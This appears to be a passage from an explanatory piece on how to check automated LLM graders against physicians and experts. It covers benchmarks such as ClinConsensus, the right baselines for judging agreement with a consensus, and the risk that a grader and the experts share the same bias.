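The trained grader agreed with the physicians more than the two groups agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a physician. A model trained on thousands of verdicts can learn the typical one and avoid each individual's slips. The researchers also tested the grader on models whose answers it hadn't seen, but the 250 cases and their criteria were apparently the same ones it had trained on. It could have learned which criteria physicians usually mark as met, an advantage it would lack on new cases.

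GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians, although its average of 0.759 is close to their 0.772. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Its scores are therefore much too low by the physicians' standard, but they may still rank the models fairly well. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 and the trained grader shared four of their top five models.

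*ClinConsensus* makes a reasonably fair comparison because it compares the graders with each group separately. Many studies instead compare a grader with the panel's average or majority verdict, which is easier to agree with. Suppose any two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.647. One clinician's scores would then correlate at about 0.76 with the average of five others. A grader that also reaches 0.76 against that average is about as good as one clinician, but it would look much better if its 0.76 were compared with the 0.647 between two clinicians.

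When a grader is tested against a consensus, the right baseline is one clinician tested against the consensus of the others. In the German flashcard study, the best automated grader had a kappa of 0.694, just below the 0.709 for a held-out physician.

Narayanan used this kind of baseline for the news summaries. The largest automated grader had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean scores, compared with 0.76 for one expert against the rest of the panel. The same grader's correlation with the crowdworkers' mean scores was 0.04. A paper that reports "agreement with humans" therefore has to specify who the raters were.

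An automated grader's scores can also match clinicians' scores because both have the same bias. In the oral cancer study, the automated grader's scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' scores. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the grader may still have shared the experts' preferences, since the experts could nearly always tell which answers had used the guideline. They therefore gave most weight to checks that need no judgment, such as whether a citation in an answer matched a passage the system had retrieved.
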